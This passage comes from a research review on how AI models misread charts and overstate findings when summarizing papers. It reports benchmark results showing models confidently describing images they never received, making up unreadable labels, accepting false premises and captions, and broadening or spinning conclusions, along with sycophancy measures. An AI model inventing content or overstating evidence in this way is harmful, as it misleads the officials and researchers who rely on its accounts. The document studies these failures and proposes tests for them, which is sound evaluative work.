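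OpenAI's estimate of how often its models deceive users in ordinary traffic fell over the same period, from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. A model can therefore become more honest overall while getting worse at admitting that a figure is missing. The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cover deception in representative conversations but do not include the missing-image test.

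Strict formats matter because software that fills a database from figures often requires a bare number. Letting the model enter "not readable" would remove some of the pressure to give one, but GPT-5.2's 54% under lenient requirements shows that this would not be enough.

Other companies' models also describe missing images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about images in 20 categories but supplied no images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of the kind commonly used in model evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. An official whose upload failed without a warning could therefore receive a fluent description of a chart that the model never received.

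These invented descriptions can lean in one direction. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each: a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photo. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but diagnoses of disease were much more common overall, and the frequent ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This shows what the model tends to answer when it has no evidence, but it is not a signed error, because without an image there is no true value to compare with. The answers may lean toward disease because medical images discussed in print tend to show it. If so, a model asked about a missing climate chart might tend to describe a rising line, but the study did not test charts.

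A model's expectations are often correct, so it is hard to notice when the model relies on them. Across six benchmarks of general and medical images and videos, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they received no images. In the same study, a small text-only model trained on questions about chest X-rays scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on unseen questions from the same benchmark, without access to any X-ray.

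The same thing could happen with policy figures. If nine in ten charts confirm what is already widely known, a model that ignores the charts and reports the common view will be right 90% of the time but wrong on every chart that shows something new.

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. If the answers barely change, the model is not using the image. The comparison is less conclusive for a single figure, because the figure may support the same answer the model would give without it. The comparison could still help an office decide which surprising figures to check by hand.

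### Blurred labels, false captions and false numbers

Removing a figure completely is an extreme case. More often, a scan is blurry or software attaches the wrong caption. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciFigBench, a benchmark for testing such situations. It contains 250 bar, line and pie charts from 187 research preprints, each with an expert description. The annotation took more than 600 hours.

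The researchers tested eight models on four main kinds of altered input:

- **Blurred labels.** They blurred one element that a reader could not work out from the rest of the figure, then asked about it.
- **False captions.** They rewrote the caption to include two or three plausible but false claims, then asked for a description of the figure.
- **False numbers.** They asked a question that assumed a value 20% to 30% away from the real one. For example, a question took an error count to be about 20 when the chart showed 14.
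- **Nonexistent elements.** They asked about something the figure did not contain, such as a benchmark line.

Other questions required information missing from the figure, such as whether a difference was statistically significant. For questions with false numbers or nonexistent elements, an answer scored 1 if the model rejected the premise, 0.5 if it hedged and 0 if it accepted the premise. For captions, the score was the share of false claims for which the model's answer matched the image instead.

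| Model | Admits the label is unreadable | False captions | False numbers | Nonexistent elements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 7% | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
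| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first two models are about equally good at reading normal figures. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 for its descriptions and answered 78.4% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 90.2 and 81.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A buyer who compared only those scores would not learn that one of them almost never admits that it can't read a label. (The caption of one chart in the paper gives Gemini's rate of admission as 90%, but the text and the results table give 71%.)

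GPT-5.2 made up an answer for 96% of the unreadable elements. In one figure, the researchers blurred the label "Academic Funding" and the model answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. Across the eight models, only 5% to 14% of invented answers were correct. When the rest of the figure did allow an inference, for example from a regular sequence of labels, 59% of GPT-5.2's answers and 66% of Gemini's were correct. Refusing to answer whenever a label is blurred would therefore lose useful inferences, so it is better for a model to answer and state that the value is inferred.

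GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable element 23% of the time when it only had to describe the figure, but 8% of the time when the researchers asked about that element directly. Gemini's rate rose from 59% to 71% with direct questions. Oamen and colleagues think training that rewards helpfulness may explain why direct questions lead models to give definite answers, but they did not test this.

The caption results are better, but still not good enough for unchecked use. GPT-5.2 and Gemini both followed the image for 89% of the false claims. If failures are independent, they would repeat at least one false claim 21% of the time (1 − 0.89²) when a caption contains two, and 30% of the time when it contains three. Phi-4 repeated almost all the claims in the captions.

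Withholding captions would not solve the problem. GPT-5.2's descriptions scored 89.6 without a caption and 91.3 with a partly false one, because the true parts of the caption helped the model write a more complete description. Models also need captions to identify error bars. But GPT-5.2 scored only 77.8 when it had to describe the same figures within their full PDF pages. The paper's text reports a loss of 2 to 5 points from page context for most models, but its results table shows larger drops for several of them.

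The false-number questions come closest to measuring signed error, because they fix the false value in advance and an answer that accepts it is wrong in a known direction. GPT-5.2's score of 0.75 means that it accepted at most a quarter of the false numbers, since any hedged answers would lower that share. If the false numbers were 25% off on average and the model's other errors canceled out, its readings would shift toward the false numbers by an average of at most about 6% of the true value. But when the model accepts a number that is 25% off, that answer is wrong by the full 25%.

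GPT-4o wrote the test questions and graded the answers, which could have favored some models. The researchers had people review the questions. When Mistral Large wrote the questions instead, GPT-5.2's score on false captions did not change, and its score on the other false premises rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Differences of that size are far too small to explain the gap between 8% and 71%.

### Charts redrawn with different data

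Blurring and false captions test what happens when the evidence is weak or the text is wrong. To test whether a model relies on prior knowledge, researchers need a clear figure whose data contradict that knowledge. A counterfactual chart comes close, since it has a known original with a different answer.

*CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) started with 440 questions about charts from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum. A model converted each chart into data and plotting code. The researchers used the code to redraw the chart with its original data, as a control, and with ten sets of altered data. A program calculated the new correct answers from the data. Fifteen models, the newest of which were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the questions. They received only the image and the question.

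These are the average accuracies of the nine commercial models.

| Source of the chart | Original | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, altered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChartQA | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| CharXiv | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |

Redrawing ChartMuseum charts did not change accuracy on average, but changing their data lowered it by 12 points. This drop alone does not show that the models were remembering the original charts or relying on what they expected, because new data can also make a chart harder to read. For example, two lines may now cross, or the answer may no longer be printed next to the mark.

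The wrong answers distinguish the two explanations. A model that relies on expectation should give the expected answer, while one that has trouble reading a harder chart should give varied wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues therefore took the charts on which a model had originally answered correctly and sorted its answers to the altered versions into three groups.

| Source and models | Correct | Repeats the old answer | Other wrong answer | Old answers as a share of errors |
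| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChartQA, commercial | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% | 7% |
| CharXiv, commercial | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% | 22% |
| ChartMuseum, commercial | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% | 22% |
| ChartQA, open | 85.1% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 16% |
| CharXiv, open | 47.3% | 14.9% | 37.8% | 28% |
| ChartMuseum, open | 41.0% | 15.8% | 43.2% | 27% |

On ChartMuseum, the commercial models got 42% of the altered charts wrong, but they repeated the original chart's answer on only 9%. Most of their errors don't match that answer, so those errors are poor evidence that the models relied on the original chart.

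Even the 9% is hard to interpret. On a question with four possible answers, a model that picks at random among the three wrong ones will repeat the old answer a third of the time, which is more than the 22% in the table. On a question with a numerical answer, random errors would almost never match the old answer. The overall shares combine both kinds of question, so they don't show how many matches are coincidences.

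The count could also be too low. If a chart originally showed 50 and now shows 80, an answer of 65 is halfway back to the old value. The three-way sorting treats this as just another wrong answer, but signed error would record it as an error of 15 points toward the old value.

The models' explanations provide some further evidence. A second model rated how much Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations reused claims about the original chart. The rating was 86.8 out of 100 when Claude repeated an old answer and 57.8 when it gave a new wrong answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. But two explanations that reach the same answer tend to share claims anyway, so part of the difference is to be expected.

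One example is more convincing. The chart shows the ages at which people do various activities, and the question is which "time waster" lasts longest. In the original chart, the answer is watching TV. After the researchers changed the data so that another activity lasted longest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose watching TV and described it as running from early childhood to age 32, which fits the original chart better than the altered one. The model might have memorized the chart, which is public, or it might have given the answer because it was plausible. The second possibility is more worrying for someone reading a summary because it could also affect charts too new for the model to have memorized.

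Other examples do not involve expectation. In one, a line peaked in a month whose label was not printed on the axis, and most of the models shown chose a nearby printed label. In another, the chart printed the numbers of parliamentary seats, and all the models shown correctly changed their answer from 47 to 72. On ChartMuseum, models generally handled altered data best when they could read the answer from text.

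Random variation explains only part of the failures. Jiang and colleagues ran five GPT models on the ChartMuseum questions two more times. Of the cases in which a model had gotten the original chart right but failed on an altered one, 67.3% recurred both times. Some failures should persist anyway, because there is no reason to expect a model that got the original right by luck to do well on ten new versions.

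Similar pairs of charts can also help train models. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to edit the plotting code of existing charts so that the same question had a different answer. Their method, ChartCF, trains a model to prefer the answer that fits the chart it is shown over the answer that fits the other chart in the pair. It also trains the model to match a given answer to the correct chart.

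With 4,000 pairs, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 61.4% to 68.9% on CharXiv. Ordinary training on 300,000 examples had raised its score to 67.4%. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B gained less, from 73.6% to 75.4%. As in the study by Khoshnoodi and Bargal, these gains came without changes to the vision encoder.

The method worked best when training left out the subtlest pairs. Training on the half of the pairs that looked most alike brought the Qwen2.5 model only to 61.8%. Differences this small are common in real figures, as when a forecast changes by a few tenths of a point. Bao and colleagues also did not check whether the remaining errors matched the unaltered charts, so their results show that the models read charts better but not necessarily that they rely less on expectation.

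### Facts that the model already knows

The original answer to a benchmark question only approximates what a model expects. A more direct test is to alter a fact that the model certainly learned in training. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chart-HQA* with LLaVA-1.5, an early open model. They swapped the values for China and the United States in a chart of countries' land areas. The model gave the same answer as before the swap, and gave it again when they removed the chart. This is consistent with reliance on memory, but it is only one question put to an old model.

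Chen and colleagues' benchmark leaves the chart unchanged and adds an assumption to the question, such as that one of the values doubles. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.7% on the ordinary questions to 62.5% on these, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 89.5% to 66.4%. Chen and colleagues present the benchmark as a response to models' reliance on memory. But the new questions require an extra step of reasoning, which could account for the entire drop, and the results don't show whether the wrong answers were the ones that would be correct without the assumption.

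Experiments with text alone show how strongly prior knowledge can affect a model's answers. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 by giving them a premise and asking whether one event causes another. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% when the premise agreed with common knowledge. It was 60% to 75% when the premise added something new, for example that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables. It fell to about 50% when the premise contradicted common knowledge, for example that heavy rain causes deserts to expand.

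Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would also score 50%. The low score therefore can't show whether the models answered from prior knowledge or at random, although Yamin and colleagues describe the responses as alternating between stored facts and the stated premise. They suggest that training models to be factual may make it harder for them to accept a premise that contradicts those facts.

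A chart that contradicts common knowledge is still evidence, unlike a premise the user has invented, so a model should report what the chart shows even if there is good reason to doubt it. The ideal summary would give the chart's value and mention that it is surprising. None of these experiments gives credit for that kind of answer.

### When the user wants a particular answer

None of the experiments above includes a user who says which conclusion they would prefer. The false-number questions in SciFigBench come closest, but they contain a false number, not a preference. A model might correct a user who says "unemployment was 5%" and still go along with one who says "I need to show that unemployment is under control".

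OpenAI measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, in general conversations. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 in 2025, the faster version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. These scores are weak evidence about sycophancy in reading charts, because the conversations were not about figures. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues don't settle whether sycophancy affects chart reading either, because they planted a false statement in a model's own reasoning, not in a message from a user with a preference.

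A test of user pressure would show a model the same figure twice. In one conversation the user hopes for a high value, and in the other for a low one. If the readings are r_high and r_low, the average pull toward the user's preference is

(r_high − r_low)/2.

With readings of 52 and 49, the pull is 1.5, whatever the true value is. A model that always reads bars a little too high makes the same error in both conversations, so the error cancels out.

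This would still miss the easiest way to please a user: choosing convenient values and reading them correctly. Suppose unemployment was 6% in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 7% in 2024. "Unemployment has fallen since 2023" and "unemployment is higher than in 2022" are both true, and every value in them has a signed error of zero. A test would also need to record which comparison the model chooses for each user. Summaries of text can similarly overstate through emphasis, misleading readers without containing a wrong number.

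### Signed error on policy figures

None of the studies in this section measures signed error on figures from policy reports, so they don't show how much models' ordinary misreadings of policy charts lean toward the expected conclusion. SciFigBench and part of the Chartographer set use scientific figures, the medical results concern images with no true value to measure error against, and the deleted-image test counts answers without checking which way they lean. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that models often invent content when a figure is missing or unreadable, and that text beside a figure can shift their answers in a known direction.

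Researchers could measure how much a model's readings lean toward the value it expects by drawing each chart twice, once with the true value below the expected one and once with it the same distance above. If the expected unemployment rate is 5%, one version would show 4% and the other 6%. Errors toward 5% would count as positive and errors away from it as negative. A model that reads everything 0.2 points too high would report 4.2% and 6.2%, and its errors would average zero. A model that leans toward its expectation might report 4.2% and 5.8%, for an average of +0.2 points. Without the pairs, a tendency to read bars too high could look like a pull toward the expected value.

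The test could be small. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 200 readings would give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.2 points in one direction, at the 5% significance level.

Finding out what the model expects is harder. Researchers can tell the model that there is no figure and ask it to guess, but its guesses may differ from the answers it relies on when it behaves as if it has seen a figure. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 performed worse when they told it to guess than when they left out the image without comment. A careful study would therefore collect answers under both conditions.

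It would also need current models, because these experiments don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. None of the chart tests is described as giving models image and code tools. Such tools should help most when prior knowledge would otherwise distort a model's reading, because measuring a bar in pixels gives the same number whether or not the result is surprising. They can't restore a blurred label, and they wouldn't stop a model from choosing the comparison its user hopes to see.

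## Comparisons of AI summaries with the papers they summarize

A model can read every value in a figure correctly and still overstate the result when it puts the figure into words. Suppose a chart shows the result of a trial of job training, with an estimated gain of 6 percentage points in employment and a wide 95% confidence interval. Both of these sentences are invented:

- Before: "Among 800 job seekers in two cities, employment was 6 points higher in the trained group (95% interval −1 to 13)."
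- After: "Job training raises employment by 6 points."

The second sentence gives the right number, so its signed error is zero. But it leaves out an interval that includes the possibility of no effect, and it presents a result from two cities as a fact about job training in general.

The studies below mostly gave models text, so they apply to figures only at this wording step. They can't show whether models overstate findings more or less when working from a chart.

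### How Peters and Chin-Yee coded conclusions

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The texts were 100 abstracts from medical journals, 100 from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles. Four of the models dated from 2023 or early 2024. The other six, tested in March 2025, included ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

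They coded a text's conclusion as generalized if it had at least one of three features:

- It was generic, meaning that it described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It was in the present tense. "The drug reduces pain" reaches beyond the sample, while "the drug reduced pain" describes what happened in the study.
- It recommended an action, such as offering a therapy to patients.

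One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries did.

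| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" prompt | Accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
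| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing research because its results did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this reads too much into a null result. The model did better than most of the others, but it still tended to broaden claims. It broadened a restricted conclusion in 22 cases and narrowed a generalized one in only 2. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

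### The comparison with expert summaries

Medical experts had also summarized the 100 full articles for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalized conclusion compared with the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

If a share p of summaries has a generalized conclusion, the odds are p/(1 − p). An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. In the table above, ChatGPT-4o's odds with a plain request are 65/35 = 1.86 and the abstracts' odds are 20/80 = 0.25. The raw odds ratio is therefore 7.4, although the share of generalized conclusions is only 3.25 times as large for ChatGPT-4o as for the abstracts.

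Peters and Chin-Yee describe the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread as meaning that five times as many summaries were generalized. If 30% of the experts' summaries had been generalized, the ratio would imply that about 68% of the models' were, a little over twice the share.

The figure also averages results from very different models. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, and none came from Claude. The odds ratio relative to the experts was about 2 for one of the GPT-4 Turbo sets, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

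### Prompts and temperature

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse, raising the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26) compared with a plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step had no significant overall effect.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. They therefore recommend a temperature of 0 for important work.

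A later study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that advice. It measured whether rewritten claims sounded more or less certain than the originals. At temperature 0, the share of claims whose certainty changed rose by between 9% and 20%, and most of the additional changes made the claim sound more certain. The two studies used different measures and mostly different models, so both results could be right, but a low temperature is not a reliable fix.

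Precise instructions seem to work better than a general request for accuracy. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news-style rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

Specific instructions also helped when a second model checked the text. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one claim in each passage, such as by changing "often" to "always". When the surrounding text was also reworded, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 60 of 77 passages. When given a short checklist of things to compare, including frequency and certainty, it wrongly approved only 1 of 78.

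### Whether broader wording is an error

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as overgeneralized if it went further than the original text, without judging whether the broader conclusion was true. Grawitch, in the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that this measures fidelity to cautious wording and can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. He argues that readers expect a summary to interpret, and that authors generalize more freely in a paper's discussion section than in its abstract.

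The last point is doubtful, since the discussion was more cautious than the abstract in most of the journals Thelwall studied. But Grawitch is right about what the measure shows. Utrecht University's announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, went beyond that by reporting "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That number comes from LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt and counts conclusions broader than the abstract, whether or not they were wrong.

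Even a true generalization in a briefing can leave out details an official needs. An official who reads that a drug is safe and effective can't tell that the trial lasted 26 weeks, and so has no reason to ask about the drug's effects after a year.

### Evidence on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the full comparison with models from 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on a single paper with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broader wording did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal.

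In the closest large test, Belem and colleagues had models rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings in the style of a newspaper. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs from the study, its judgments agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did.

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
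| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so not all models tend to overstate claims. The newspaper style may also lead to stronger wording. But in published news reports of the same findings, certainty changed in only 23.9% of cases.

Belem and colleagues also tested five mostly smaller models on 500 whole abstracts, in a task meant to resemble a literature review. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. People have validated the judge's ratings less thoroughly on whole documents.

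ChatGPT-5 also seems to choose broad wording more often than people do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and two models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Most people chose "this study suggests", as did DeepSeek-V3.1. This was a survey question, so it does not show how often either model would use such wording in a summary.

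*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on papers about microbes and cancer. Each model gave 75 long answers, and none contained invented or distorted information. With only 75 answers per model, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 4%. Both models left out relevant information in about nine out of ten answers.

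None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

### Slanted abstracts

A summary can match its source and still mislead if the source is slanted. Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that audits in different fields of medicine have found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Because Peters and Chin-Yee's method uses the source as the standard, it would count a summary that copied the spin as faithful.

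Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how spin affects 22 models, the newest from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main results were not significant, along with versions that experts had rewritten to remove the spin.

One trial compared how long two treatments kept breast cancer from progressing. The hazard ratio was 0.92 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.14), so the data were compatible with treatment A lowering the rate of progression by as much as 26% or raising it by as much as 14%. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other treatment and that the results slightly favored it, but the rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective".

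On a scale from 0 to 10, models rated the treatment's benefit an average of 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for cancer specialists in an earlier study. Spin influenced even models that could recognize it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, but spin still raised its ratings more than it raised the specialists'.

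The models' plain-language summaries also kept the spin. Three models that rated these summaries scored the benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the source had spin. No people rated the summaries, and Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models had added to the spin or only repeated it.

Asking a model to look for spin before it rated the treatment reduced the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The method helped less on a larger set of abstracts from other fields, where GPT-4o had written the neutral versions.

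People pass on slanted claims too. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study of health news by Sumner and colleagues, in which 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not.

The sources themselves may also contain fewer hedges than before. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. AI-assisted writing is a plausible cause, though the comparison can't prove it. If authors' AI tools have already removed hedges from an abstract, comparing a summary with that abstract won't reveal the loss.

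### Stronger claims or expected ones

Overstatement makes any finding simpler and stronger, while directional error shifts a finding toward the expected or desired conclusion. Both turn a weak but expected benefit into a firm one, so readers can distinguish them only when a result is null or surprising. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Finding | Overstatement | Directional error |
| --- | --- | --- |
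| Weak benefit, as expected | "The drug works" | "The drug works" |
| No significant benefit, though people expected one | "The drug does not work" | "The drug helps" |
| Weak sign of harm, though people expected a benefit | "The drug is harmful" | "The drug is safe" |

The little evidence available fits overstatement better than a shift toward popular belief. One trial in Peters and Chin-Yee's set found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of extra heartbeat. GPT-3.5's summary turned this into a general claim in the present tense, that coffee does not significantly increase them. The summary broadened the null result but did not reverse it, although many people believe that coffee disturbs the heartbeat.

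Belem and colleagues tested the idea more systematically by asking models whether they agreed with each scientific claim. Agreement barely correlated (about −0.1) with whether the model later strengthened or weakened the claim.

The results on spin lean toward the hoped-for conclusion, at least partly because of the abstracts themselves. The researchers had replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A", so the models could not easily draw on what they had learned about a particular drug. Their training could still bias them toward concluding that new treatments generally work, because journals publish more successes than failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing this by giving models the plans of 200 to 500 completed trials, asking how likely each was to succeed, and comparing the answers with the real outcomes. It reports no results.

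None of these studies counts how often models strengthen a null result and how often they reverse one. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Patricia Thaine, a co-founder of Private AI, suggests testing which types of claim models overgeneralize most. Null results would be a good type to test first.

Overstating a null result can do as much harm as reversing it. In the job-training example, the difference was not significant, but the interval extends to a gain of 13 points, so the effect is uncertain and it would be wrong to conclude that "job training does not raise employment."

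Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 medical reviews and asked 284 questions about the reviews' conclusions. The possible answers included "no difference" and "uncertain effect". The best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% correctly. Accuracy fell as the evidence became less certain, and all the models were less skeptical of weak studies than the researchers who wrote the reviews.

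## Accuracy studies of data extraction for literature reviews

Reviewers who pool results across studies need means, standard errors and sample sizes, but many papers publish some of these only as plots. The 2026 meta-analysis *Efficacy of Epimedii Folium and related preparations in experimental osteoporosis* took the data for 116 of its 374 comparisons (31%) from graphs. *Figure format and the accuracy of AI-assisted reconstruction of Kaplan–Meier survival data* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 86 of 98 cancer trial reports showed overall survival as a curve in the main article.

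Researchers can check an extracted number against a reference value, which is harder to do with the wording of a summary.

### Reading figures by hand

Rohatgi's *WebPlotDigitizer* is a common tool. The user clicks on known points on the axes and then on the data points, and the software converts pixel positions into values by interpolation. Suppose 0 is at pixel 400 and 50 is at pixel 100, counting from the top of the image. A bar that ends at pixel 160 then has the value 40. If the user clicks three pixels too low when marking 50, the software gives the bar a value of 40.4, and every other bar in the chart is also 1% too high.

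Two people often extract the data independently to catch such mistakes. For *Comparative Efficacy of First-Line Therapeutic Options for ES-SCLC*, a comparison of lung cancer treatments, two investigators each digitized every survival curve and compared results. The osteoporosis reviewers had no separate readings to compare, so they could not calculate how well their extractors agreed.

People make a fair number of errors when reading values from figures, even with digitizing software. Carstensen cites a study of figures from randomized trials in which two raters' digitized values agreed with the trial authors' own data 75% and 73% of the time, compared with 66% and 69% when the raters estimated values without the software. These percentages depend on how close a reading had to be to count as agreement, and Carstensen does not report that threshold.

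In *A systematic review and meta analysis of measurement properties*, two raters digitized 170 points with a reliability of 0.99 but differed by 6% on average. Reliability can be that high when the points vary widely, so it is a poor measure of the size of individual errors.

In *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, four people digitized 43 time-series graphs, and one of them averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds per graph. They read the outcome values very accurately. But depending on the person, between 9% and 35% of the graphs had important errors in the time points, probably because the tick marks did not line up with the data.

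### Why accuracy on text says little about figures

Published accuracy rates for automated extraction come mainly from text and tables. According to *Digital Tools to Support the Systematic Review Process*, 84% of published extraction algorithms used only titles and abstracts, which rarely contain all the numbers a meta-analysis needs.

Studies of whole papers often report one overall score. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, a system using GPT-4o reached 72.6% accuracy across all variables and one using o3 reached 75.3% on later data, but numerical extraction was still inadequate. *Manalyzer* (2025) has a test set of 729 papers and scores text separately, but it combines tables with images, so a high score for that category could come entirely from tables.

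*From Papers to Property Tables* (Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates the sources of the data better. Gemini 3 Pro collected 37 kinds of information about experiments on metals from 30 papers. The model took each value from text or tables if it could, calculated it from other values if not, and read it from a figure only as a last resort. A number counted as correct if it was within 0.5% of the reference value.

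| Source of the value | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Text or tables | 94.93% |
| Calculation | 92.04% |
| Figures | 83.49% |
| All 11,967 data points | 94.69% |

The error rate was more than three times as high for figures as for text and tables, but this barely affected the overall accuracy of 94.69%. If that total weights every data point equally, at most about 2% of the data points can have come from figures. A reviewer who relied on the overall accuracy would greatly underestimate the errors in data extracted from papers that report their results mainly in plots.

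The test itself may explain part of the gap. People digitized the reference values for figures by hand, and a 0.5% tolerance is much smaller than the 6% by which the two raters above differed. Some of the model's "errors" could therefore be errors in the reference values. The model also used figures only when a paper gave no easier source, and those papers may have had worse figures.

### Bar charts, line charts and scatter plots

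The studies of ordinary charts differ in what they tested, so their scores are not a ranking.

Cardaras, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data*, used bar charts from ten published trials of treatments for an eye disease. Their system uses conventional image processing instead of a language model. The reference values were averages of two people's readings, made with WebPlotDigitizer.

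Carstensen used synthetic charts, whereas Polak and Morgan (2025), in *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract points from randomly selected published plots with two axes. The model then wrote code to redraw each plot and compared the result with the original. Roy, Grisan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text and Tables*, tested four models on papers about ceramics that convert pressure into electricity.

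| Study | Sample | Tolerance or measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardaras and colleagues | 28 bar charts | Within 5% of the human average | 79.1% of bars found; 81.2% of those within 5% |
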